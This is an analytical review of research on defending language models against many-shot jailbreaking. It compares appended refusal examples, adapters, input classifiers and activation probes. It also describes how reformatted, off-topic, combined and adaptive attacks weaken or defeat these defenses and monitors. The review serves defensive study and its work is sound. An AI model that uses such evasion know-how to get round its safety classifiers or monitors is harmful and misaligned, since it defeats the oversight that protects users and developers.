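Chen and colleagues arrived at SafeEnd through a theory of why many-shot jailbreaking works. The theory builds on *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), which shows mathematically that adding text to a prompt has the same effect on a model's output as a particular change to its weights.

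Most language models are transformers, built from a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer collects information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes what it collected, beginning by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Suppose the attention layer outputs a for a token in the question when the question stands alone, and a + d when examples come before it. The network then computes W(a + d). It would get the same result without the examples if its weights were W + ΔW, where

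ΔW = (W·d)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², so ΔW·a equals W·d. With single numbers in place of matrices, let W = 3, a = 2 and d = 1. With the examples, the network computes 3 × (2 + 1) = 9. Without them, it would need a weight of 4.5 to get the same result, since 4.5 × 2 = 9. The stored weights don't change, so the next prompt starts from the original model.

From there, Chen and colleagues reason as follows:

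1. Real fine-tuning on harmful question-answer pairs would change the weights in small steps, each making one of the harmful answers likelier.
2. Harmful examples in a prompt produce similar steps implicitly.
3. If the steps are small, their effects on the activations for the user's question simply add up, so more examples move the activations further.
4. A refusal example produces a step in the opposite direction. In symbols, the total movement is ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x), where x is the question.
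5. One refusal can cancel many harmful examples because safety training has concentrated the model's refusals in a small region of its activations, which makes the refusal's step unusually large.

As evidence for the movement, they placed 1 to 16 harmful examples before a harmful question and recorded the model's activations at the last token. They then projected the activations onto two dimensions chosen to show the differences among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the activations lay among those for harmful prompts. As the number of examples grew, the activations moved steadily, and at 16 they lay entirely on the harmless side in both Llama and Qwen.

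The movement seems real, but it can't fully explain the attack. At 32 shots, twice the number that supposedly moved the question across the boundary, Qwen still complied only 22 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also don't report how harmless examples affect the activations for the same question. That comparison would be useful because Kim and colleagues found that long runs of harmless examples can produce jailbreaks too. If harmless examples moved the activations just as far, the movement would reflect the prompt's length or format more than its harmful content.

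### Do examples really act like training?

Dherin and colleagues' formula is exact, but it doesn't show that the model learns from its examples by gradient descent, the procedure used in training. They write the sequence of implicit weight changes as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this follows from algebra, since any sequence of additions to a set of weights can be written that way. To show that the steps reduce the model's error on the examples, they had to assume a simplified form of attention and choose suitable weights by hand.

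They also compared the implicit changes with real fine-tuning in a transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers. Both reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. This is good evidence for that small model, but refusing requests in a chat model is a very different task. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics and suggests studying language models in future work.

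Earlier comparisons on language models gave little support to the idea that learning from examples in a prompt works like fine-tuning. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) compared how the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model's attention layers changed when it saw examples of classification tasks in the prompt and when it was fine-tuned on them. On a scale where 0 means unrelated changes and 1 means changes in the same direction, the similarity was between 0.04 and 0.17 on five tasks, compared with 0.04 to 0.18 for an untrained model, which can't learn from examples. On a second measure, which compared where the model directs its attention, the trained model did better than the untrained one on three of the five tasks.

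Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads examples, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, while in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on the layers above. A version of fine-tuning without this difference was somewhat closer to learning from the prompt. Its average similarity on the first measure was 0.17, up from 0.10 but still low. They conclude that there is little evidence for a close match, though a looser one remains possible.

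The order of examples is another difficulty for the theory. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, note that ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples in a batch and so ignores their order, whereas language models are highly sensitive to it. Chen and colleagues' formula for the activations is also a sum that ignores order, so by itself it predicts the same protection wherever the refusal goes. But in their position test, the success rate was 58.0 or 4.2 percent depending on position. A version of the theory with sequential steps could account for order, but Chen and colleagues don't derive how much difference it should make.

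The same formula divides the sum by the number of examples, so if every example pushed equally hard in the same direction, 256 of them would move the activations no further than one. The formula can't explain why longer attacks are stronger without another assumption, such as a step size that grows with the number of examples.

Some evidence also suggests that the effects of examples don't simply add up. *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?* describes tests on four models with prompts that mixed harmful and harmless examples, all with helpful answers. Adding harmless examples made some models less likely to comply with harmful requests and others more likely, so a developer can't assume from the theory that a given example will shift every model's behavior in the same direction.

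### One refusal against hundreds of examples

SafeEnd can work against 256 harmful examples only if one refusal counteracts far more than one of them. Chen and colleagues' evidence for this comes from actual training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful question-answer pairs, which raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 95.5 percent. They then trained it for ten passes on a single refusal, chosen by an algorithm from 256 candidates, and the rate fell to zero. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 98.8 to 10.0 percent, slightly below its level before the harmful fine-tuning.

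SafeEnd uses the same refusal, but as text that the model reads once. Zhang and colleagues chose the refusal for its effect on the weights, and ten passes of training change how the model processes every later prompt. A few dozen tokens at the end of one prompt might have a similar effect, but this needs separate evidence. Chen and colleagues plot how harmful examples move the activations, but they do not show that adding the refusal moves them back.

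The refusal can't change the question's activations, because in these models the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Since the refusal comes after the question, ΔZ_safe(x) is exactly zero. Dherin and colleagues' formula gives the same result, because the implicit change for a token is zero when the added text doesn't alter the attention layer's output at that token.

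Any effect must therefore arise later, in the refusal, the marker that opens the reply, or the reply itself. When the model starts writing, it can draw on both the harmful examples and the refusal, and the refusal may well have the stronger influence. The theory fails for a refusal placed after the question, where the defense works, though it could perhaps be restated for the position where the reply begins. A refusal at the start or in the middle of the prompt can change the question's activations, but it gives little protection.

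A simpler explanation is that models give extra weight to the latest example of how the assistant behaves, especially one right before the reply. This would also explain why SafeEnd worked against Crescendo and X-teaming, which don't rely on a long series of harmful examples. Researchers could test this by putting other text in the same place, such as a harmless question with a helpful answer, a one-sentence warning, or the ten refusals from In-Context Defense. If a harmless exchange worked as well, the defense would not depend on the example being a refusal.

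### How a harmless question still gets an answer

SafeEnd puts its refusal example after the user's question, so the latest request in the prompt is the one about security checks, which the assistant has already refused. To help an ordinary user who asked for the capital of Peru, the model has to go back and answer the earlier question.

The paper gives the order of the parts and says that the model processes them together, but it doesn't specify where the role tags go. The added exchange could be quoted text inside the user's message, followed by the real reply. The question would then clearly still need an answer. The exchange could also be a separate pair of turns, after which the software prompts the assistant for another reply. In that case, a model could reasonably treat the conversation as having moved on.

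The results on harmless tasks show that the models usually answered the right question. Llama scored 77.8 percent on the mathematics problems in GSM8K with SafeEnd and 78.1 percent without it, and it could not have scored that high with SafeEnd if it had kept responding to the request about security checks. Whatever layout the researchers used worked on those tests, but someone who adds the exchange differently may not get the same result. Chen and colleagues also warn that the added exchange could interact with an application's formatting or system prompt.

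The layout also makes a low attack success rate harder to interpret. The judge, LlamaGuard-3, labels replies only as safe or unsafe, so a confused reply about security checks would count as a success for the defense, just like a clear refusal. Such confusion could be more common after a long attack than after a single mathematics problem. Reading a sample of the replies would show whether it is, but the paper doesn't report how many were clear refusals.

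The largest loss in the long-document tests was 0.7 points, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that length alone isn't a problem. But those tests don't resemble a harmless prompt built from hundreds of examples, such as the translator's sample sentences.

### How fair the comparison is

SafeEnd looks better than training in general because the two fine-tuned defenses it was compared with, MTSA and MUSE, were designed for harmful conversations that develop over several turns, not for hundreds of invented exchanges in one prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama-3.1-8B on many-shot attacks, and their results on harmful questions were about as good as SafeEnd's, although the requests and judges were different. Their model also resisted the insult attacks. Chen and colleagues didn't test such attacks, and an example of refusing a harmful request may not help much when the user's question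 is harmless.

The most important missing comparison is with the Cautionary Warning Defense, which also adds text after the question and had worked well on Claude 2.0. Without it, there's no good reason to think a refusal example works better than a written warning in the same place. A warning has the practical advantage of not putting another request between the user's question and the answer.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation needs more human judges and attackers who adapt to the defense. Adaptive attackers matter because SafeEnd adds the same text every time.

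### Instructions lose their effect in long prompts

SafeEnd's position test used a refusal example and fairly short prompts. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, September 2026) found a similar weakness in written instructions at the front of much longer prompts. It compared instructions in the system prompt with small changes to the model's internal processing, which apply at every token and so don't get farther away as the prompt grows.

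To make these changes, they had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from the model. Most were stories about AI characters, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant advises someone facing a dilemma. They made a second collection the same way from an invented handbook on careful work that had no ethical content. None of the training documents contained a jailbreak or a harmful request.

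They then trained two kinds of add-on for small open-weight models, mainly Qwen3.5-4B. One is a low-rank adapter, a compact set of changes to the weights, and the other adds a learned vector to the activations, with a strength that depends on what the model is processing. For each kind, they trained one version on each collection and subtracted the handbook version from the constitution version to get a "constitutional adapter". The subtraction was meant to remove the effects of the documents' style and keep those of their values. The first kind is a training-based defense and the second acts on activations, so neither modifies the prompt.

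The length test used two fixed jailbreak prompts that tell the model to treat its refusal as something to reverse. Up to 65,536 tokens of padding from a 1908 book about the history of horses separated the system prompt from the jailbreak. With no defense, the model resisted 45 percent of the attacks without padding, 53 percent with 8,192 tokens of padding, and 36 percent with 65,536.

System prompts helped without padding, but their benefit shrank as the padding grew, until the model did worse with them than with no defense. The adapters stayed effective at every padding length, as did a simpler method that adds a "refusal direction" to the activations. Lowet and Kurzeja show the results with padding only in a chart. They suggest that system prompts work through the model's attention to them, which weakens with distance.

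In a many-shot attack, the shots separate the system prompt from the question. Adding more shots would therefore both strengthen the harmful pattern and weaken the developer's instructions. Text placed after the question avoids this weakening. But the study didn't include many-shot attacks or try putting the instructions at the end. Its pages about horses also don't push a model towards harmful answers, as the invented dialogues in an attack do.

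The table compares attack success rates against each defense on Qwen3.5-4B without padding, averaged over three training runs for the adapters. ActorAttack, like Crescendo, approaches the harmful request gradually over many turns.

| Defense | Fixed jailbreak prompts | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56% | 99% | 95% |
| Short safety instruction | 36% | 96% | 90% |
| Summary of the constitution | 13% | 99% | 92% |
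| Refusal direction | 22% | 91% | 88% |
| Adapter, weights | 1% | 75% | 59% |
| Adapter, activations | 25% | 84% | 51% |

Crescendo still succeeded three times out of four against the best adapter, which makes SafeEnd's 0.0 percent against the same kind of attack look more surprising. The two studies used different models, attackers and judges, so their results don't contradict each other. Running SafeEnd in Lowet and Kurzeja's setup would be a good test of it.

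The adapters also impair the model much more in ordinary use than Chen and colleagues report for SafeEnd. The weight-based adapter raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 5 to about 24 percent and cut the share of programming tasks the model solved from 46 to 25 percent. With the activation-based adapter, the model solved about 38 percent of the programming tasks but refused slightly more of the harmless questions than with the weight-based one. Developers can adjust the strength of either adapter for each conversation, so they could reserve the stronger settings for users who appear to be attempting a jailbreak.

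## Classifying long prompts before the model reads them

A warning or refusal example added to every prompt also affects innocent users. A developer can avoid this by using an input classifier to find suspicious prompts and modifying only those. Plain many-shot attacks are easy to detect because they consist almost entirely of harmful text. It is much harder to find one harmful request in a very long prompt, or to let through a harmless document that resembles an attack.

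### Reading a prompt whole, in pieces or through a probe

Some input classifiers are language models that read the whole prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude models for this task. They put the entire input in a template that describes the task, and the classifier outputs its classification as the next token. Such a classifier can relate different parts of a prompt, for example by detecting that a vague final question follows 200 harmful answers. But it has to process every token, so longer prompts require more computation.

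A classifier's context window may be much shorter than that of the model it protects. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from Meta, can take only 8,192 tokens. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) used it as a guard and cut out the middle of any prompt that was too long. The longest attacks on Claude 2.0 had nearly 70,000 tokens, and this guard could have processed at most 12 percent of those tokens.

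A developer can instead split the prompt into pieces, classify each one separately and flag the whole prompt if any piece looks harmful. Each piece fits in the classifier's context window, and a short harmful passage makes up a larger share of its piece than of the whole prompt. However, the classifier can't detect connections between pieces, and each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

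A probe needs much less additional computation than either method because it reads activations that the protected model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. Because the protected model has to read the prompt before a probe can judge it, a probe can prevent a harmful reply but can't save the computation used to process the attack.

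### Why the plain attack is easy to detect

Peng and colleagues put Llama Guard 2 in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the plain many-shot attack never succeeded. The guard's short context window didn't matter because, at about 300 tokens per shot, it still held more than 20 harmful exchanges, any one of which might have triggered the guard. Llama Guard 2 is small and old by current standards, so newer classifiers should also detect the plain attack easily.

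The researchers had to alter the attack to get past Llama Guard 2. The guard is itself a language model that tends to follow instructions, so text in a prompt can mislead it as well as the model it protects. Even the altered attack never worked against GPT-4o.

The main aim of the study was to find out how quickly a developer could adapt a guard to new attacks. The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak, including the altered many-shot attack, and gave the defense only a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each kind, aimed at other harmful requests. They compared five ways of using these variations:

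- fine-tuning the guard on them
- showing the guard the known attacks most similar to the new prompt
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- writing text-matching rules
- writing a reminder to add after the user's prompt

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the average success rate by 99.6 percent on new attacks of the same form and by 93.6 percent on variants the guard hadn't seen. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Fine-tuning needed the generated variations to work this well. Without them, attacks still succeeded 12 percent of the time, compared with about 1.3 percent with 1,000 variations per kind. Without variations, the reminder did better than fine-tuning, but adding them improved it little.

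These averages cover all six kinds of attack, and the unseen variant of the many-shot attack differed only in having more shots, which is a mild change. The approach also can't prevent the first successful attack, since the developer has to notice one before adapting to it. Peng and colleagues caution that it may not be enough on its own where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

### Finding one harmful request in a long prompt

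Harmful content is harder to detect when most of the prompt is harmless. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guard models on prompts of about 250 to 32,000 tokens. As the prompts grew, the share of harmful content that the guards caught fell by more than 50 percent on average. The researchers compared prompts padded with harmless text to prompts that repeated the harmful passage. They concluded that the guards caught less because harmful text made up a smaller share of the prompt, not because the prompt was longer. Checking prompts in pieces, with settings chosen partly by prompt length, improved the average score of six guards by 22 percent.

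Dilution should matter little for the plain many-shot attack, which consists mostly of harmful text at any length. The arithmetic of a simple probe shows why. The probe gives each token a score, with higher scores for more suspicious tokens, and averages them:

score = (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ stands for the activations at token j, and w is a set of learned weights. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, while every harmless token scores −0.1. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average is 0.41, so a probe that flags anything above zero catches the request. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.1, so the probe misses the request. A many-shot attack made up almost entirely of harmful tokens would score close to 5 at either length.

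Kramár, Engels and colleagues ran into this problem at Google DeepMind and described it in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and trained nearly all of them only on short prompts and conversations. To test the probes on long prompts, they placed a harmful request before, after or inside a large amount of harmless code. They made harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

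| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
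| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% |

An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant. But every harmless token still gets some weight, and hundreds of thousands of them can outweigh one harmful request. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but then a few odd tokens in a million can set off the probe. As a compromise, the selected probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

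Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The selected probe did nearly as well on long prompts without those extra resources, and the findings informed the probes Google has since deployed on Gemini. Among the language models, Flash-Lite missed more than half of the attacks, so a classifier whose context window fits the whole prompt may still miss the harmful part.

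Kramár and colleagues name many-shot jailbreaking as one of the attacks their probes should withstand, but they didn't test it separately. A plain many-shot attack with examples about hacking should be easier to detect than the attacks in their test. Their test is closer to some of Kim and colleagues' prompts, which put a long run of harmless examples before a harmful request. A probe trained only on cyberattacks would probably miss an attack that elicits insults.

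### Harmless documents that look like attacks

A classifier could recognize a many-shot attack by its harmful content or by its long series of questions and answers, but harmless prompts can have either. A moderator might paste in hundreds of abusive messages to sort, and a researcher might upload a paper that quotes jailbreaks. A company might ask for a summary of a year's customer-service chats.

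Even shorter prompts can cause false alarms if they're about a related subject. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7 percent of harmless questions about security and 11.5 percent of harmless conversations about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3, 14 and 20 percent of the same three groups. Kramár and colleagues deliberately tuned the probes to avoid false alarms on ordinary prompts, counting each one as 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. This makes sense for a service with many ordinary users, but it means security professionals have more of their harmless prompts flagged.

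More evidence comes from prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in outside text. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on scientific papers, résumés, code changes and email threads, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. A typical hidden command told the model to give a paper a high score. The table shows the range of error rates on the benchmark's artificial examples across the four kinds of document.

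| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| DeBERTa, embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |

Most detectors either flagged a large share of the harmless documents or missed a large share of the attacks. PIShield raised no false alarms on code changes and missed 13 percent of the attacks in them, but it missed 85 percent of the attacks in email threads. Results on real documents were similar. Splitting the documents into shorter segments led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and no detector had a good balance at any segment length.

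Liu and colleagues conclude that defenses that work on short inputs can fail on long ones. Their most direct evidence comes from tests of defenses that try to make the model ignore or avoid the hidden command, in which they used the same papers and varied only how much of each paper the model was given. Attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B, a model fine-tuned to ignore such commands, never succeeded when it was given only the abstract, but succeeded 78 percent of the time when it was given the full paper. Liu and colleagues didn't run this comparison on the detectors alone, though the results with segments suggest that length mattered for them too.

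Only some of this applies to many-shot jailbreaking. A hidden command is a tiny part of a long document, so the surrounding text can conceal it, while the plain many-shot attack is harmful throughout. The false alarms are more relevant, because a many-shot detector also has to let papers, code and email threads through. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 95 percent of the harmless email threads, which resemble dialogues, but it also flagged 75 percent of the harmless papers, so the dialogue format can't fully explain the false alarms. These detectors look for commands addressed to a model, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to those of a classifier trained to find harmful dialogues.

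### What happens to a flagged prompt

The simplest response to a flagged prompt is to block it, but then a user whose harmless prompt was flagged by mistake gets no answer. If a warning is added to the prompt instead, the model can still answer a harmless question. One such warning cut the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 from 61 to 2 percent.

The developer can also send suspicious prompts to a stronger, more expensive classifier. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a Gemini model. This combination could make fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

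A false alarm in the first stage of such a system uses some extra computing time but doesn't affect the user unless the second stage makes the same mistake. The first stage can therefore flag prompts on much weaker evidence than a classifier that blocks them directly.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system used an input classifier and an output classifier to block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. They also trained the classifiers on automatically generated attacks, some of them long. They credit the output classifier with mitigating many-shot jailbreaking. This makes sense because it reads only the reply, and the number of shots in the prompt doesn't change how harmful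 a given reply looks.

To test an early version, the researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions about weapons. They estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. On a sample of the participants' prompts, the input classifier alone cut the success rate from about 14 to 2 percent, and the two classifiers together cut it to 0.5 percent.

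None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because participants chose their own methods and the paper doesn't report how many tried long many-shot prompts. The early version also refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict for ordinary use.

A later version, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and focused on chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of a large set of generated jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent, and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points. It also required 23.7 percent more computation, most of which probably went to reading prompts. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies about 600, so the input classifier would have to process 97 percent of the text.

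Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the prompt first and then monitors the reply in the context of the prompt. They did this because testers had found attacks in which the prompt and the reply each looked harmless when judged separately. The exchange classifier was harder to attack but used 50 percent more compute, so they added a first stage that used less compute, and finally made that first stage a probe. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

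| System | Computing cost of the safeguards | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the probe's score with Haiku's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of those the probe sent to Haiku. Assuming the older design still added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, the final one would add less than 1 percent.

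The improvement in false refusals is smaller than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system also hasn't been shown to be harder to attack than the intermediate ones. If it had been as vulnerable as the system in the third row, testers would still have found at most one serious weakness about half the time.

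None of these figures is specific to long prompts. Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their detailed probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens, enough for about 65 shots, and give no separate result for many-shot attacks. Their probe uses a moving average of recent scores, so a harmful passage is averaged only with nearby text, not the whole prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested a simpler probe, also with a moving average. It missed 1.7 percent of very long attacks but flagged 13.6 percent of very long harmless prompts. If Anthropic's probe behaved similarly at that length, the second classifier would have to check many more long prompts.

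## How the defenses hold up when the attack changes

Most tests of these defenses use the plain attack, an ordinary-looking dialogue whose topics match the real request, but attackers can change it. A reformatted attack uses different labels, layout or language. An off-topic attack has no shots on the subject of the real request. A composed attack adds another jailbreaking technique. An adaptive attack may involve any of these changes, but the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defense. For example, an attacker who knows that a host removes role tags will write the dialogue with other labels.

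### Changed labels

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 with the user and assistant labels swapped, translated into another language, or replaced with "Question" and "Answer". The changes moved the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same, so each added shot still helped the attacker about as much as before. If anything, the changes made the attack stronger. The researchers suggest this is because the altered dialogues looked unlike the conversations used in safety training.

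They ran this test only on attacks that elicit insults, and they translated the labels but not the dialogue. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when the real request is harmful or when the whole attack is in another language.

On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changed labels weakened the attack instead, especially with harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this happened partly because the model couldn't interpret the unfamiliar labels. If so, tag removal would protect a larger model less, because it would interpret the new labels more easily. Claude 2.0's results on insults fit this explanation, but neither study tested changed labels with harmful questions on a large model.

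Fine-tuning remained effective against imitation tags, even in insult attacks, but the training data also contained imitation tags, apparently from the same set as the test tags. A layout without tags, such as a dialogue written as a story, would be a harder test of whether the model had learned to recognize the behavior and not just the format.

### Shots on other topics

Someone who wants dangerous information may not have any examples of it to put in the shots. Anil and colleagues found that a narrow set of off-topic shots failed, but a diverse mix still worked. The diverse mix was weaker than the usual attack in most categories, but about as effective for deceptive requests.

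The HarmBench results were similar. Drawing all the shots from the same category as the request helped the attacker, mainly when there were few shots, but the attack also worked without this.

Kim and colleagues found that varying the topics of the examples gave the attack no consistent advantage. They took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model write new ones. Kim and colleagues wonder whether the attack works better with harmful material that the target model hasn't seen before. Their prompts also opened with an instruction to misbehave, which may have made the attack depend less on the examples and therefore on their topics.

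Off-topic shots shouldn't cause much trouble for a classifier that covers many kinds of harm, since the shots are still harmful. They are a bigger problem for one that covers a single subject, such as weapons or hacking. It might not flag hundreds of shots about fraud, and would then have to detect the attack from the final request alone.

### Long prompts without harmful examples

Kim and colleagues' main finding is that context length itself can weaken a model's safety, even when the examples are not harmful. This is a problem for any detector that looks for harmful examples, because the only harmful text in the prompt may be the request and any instruction that comes with it.

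In the *LongGuard* tests by Chen and colleagues, harmless padding reduced guard models' detection rate for harmful content from 76 to 25 percent, while repeating the harmful passage reduced it only from 85 to 68 percent. The plain many-shot attack resembles the repeated passage, so a detector's results on that attack will overstate how well it detects attacks that include harmless examples.

A classifier applied separately to the final request would avoid this dilution, but it could miss a request whose meaning depends on earlier text. Applying the classifier to the model's answer avoids both problems.

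Extra length doesn't help attackers on every model. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to their prompts. Some models refused more often as the prompts grew, while others refused less often at the same lengths. Among models with context windows of one to two million tokens, performance on both harmless and harmful tasks fell by more than half at 100,000 tokens. An agent that accepts a harmful task in a long context may therefore do it badly. Because the models responded differently, it is hard to predict one model's behavior in long contexts from tests of another.

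### Attacks joined with other techniques

Anil and colleagues combined many-shot jailbreaking with two other techniques. One of them, which needs no access to the model's weights, pits the model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training. Adding this technique raised the success rate at every prompt length on requests about illegal or regulated goods. In a separate test on HarmBench, combining 128 shots with other jailbreaks raised the success rate from 31 to about 40 percent.

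The other technique was an adversarial suffix, which the researchers optimized using the weights of other models. It helped the attack much less in longer prompts than in prompts without shots, and they suspect it worked only in certain positions. A suffix they optimized for a prompt that included shots didn't show the same strong dependence on length. The mixed result may therefore reflect a weakness of the first suffix, not of combined attacks in general.

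These experiments used Claude 2.0 with no defense beyond its usual safety training. Chen and colleagues, who developed SafeEnd, compared defenses more directly. They tested them against PANDAS, a strengthened many-shot attack by Ma and colleagues that adds other techniques to the invented dialogue. The table gives success rates for AdvBench requests on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defense | Plain attack | PANDAS |
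| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.8% | 96.0% |
| In-Context Defense | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| MTSA (fine-tuning) | 32.0% | 41.0% |
| MUSE (fine-tuning) | 29.5% | 38.0% |
| SafeEnd | 4.5% | 4.9% |

The top row also tests Meta's training, since Meta had fine-tuned the Llama 3 models to resist many-shot attacks. The strengthened attack succeeded on nearly every request. It raised the success rate much less on HarmBench requests, from 63.5 to 68.0 percent, and by at most half a percentage point on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

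On Llama, In-Context Defense prevented between 12 and 15 percent of the successes in all eight combinations of attack and request set, and MTSA prevented between 55 and 58 percent. Such uniform results are odd, because the four attacks work in quite different ways and we would expect a defense to do better against some than others. This is another reason to want a replication.

Combining many-shot jailbreaking with a second technique is a particular problem for training that only raises the intercept, because the second technique can lower it again. Training that flattens the slope should do better, because extra shots would add nothing and the second technique would have to succeed more or less on its own. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model is the obvious one to test, but they didn't try any combined attacks.

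Added text is vulnerable for a different reason. It works only while the model gives it more weight than the rest of the prompt. In Xie and colleagues' test with email addresses, a single invented reply removed most of a reminder's effect. SafeEnd's results against PANDAS are much more encouraging, but they cover only one attack, whose designers did not have SafeEnd in mind.

### Attackers who know the defense

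Researchers have tested many defenses against other jailbreaks with attackers who know how the defense works, and most did poorly. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* used the deliberately easy task of stopping a small model from ever writing the word "purple". The attackers had the model's weights. After training on adversarial suffixes, the model blocked every new suffix made for its earlier version, but fewer than 10 percent of those made for the newly trained version.

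Defenses that act on the prompt did little better. Paraphrasing blocked almost every attack at first, but only 10 to 38 percent of attacks adapted to it. The perplexity filter's block rate fell from 100 percent to at most 24 percent. Four refusal examples at the start of the prompt, a small version of In-Context Defense, blocked no more than 7 percent. These attacks used suffixes instead of shots, so the results are only indirect evidence about many-shot jailbreaking. Still, a defense that can't enforce a ban on one word is unlikely to do much better at blocking harmful advice, which is a much vaguer category.

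Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses with several kinds of adaptive attack. For each defense, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. The table shows the results for prompting, training and filtering defenses.

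| Type | Defense | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks, while most of the other defenses target prompt injection. The researchers used different tests for different defenses, so readers can't use the table to rank them.

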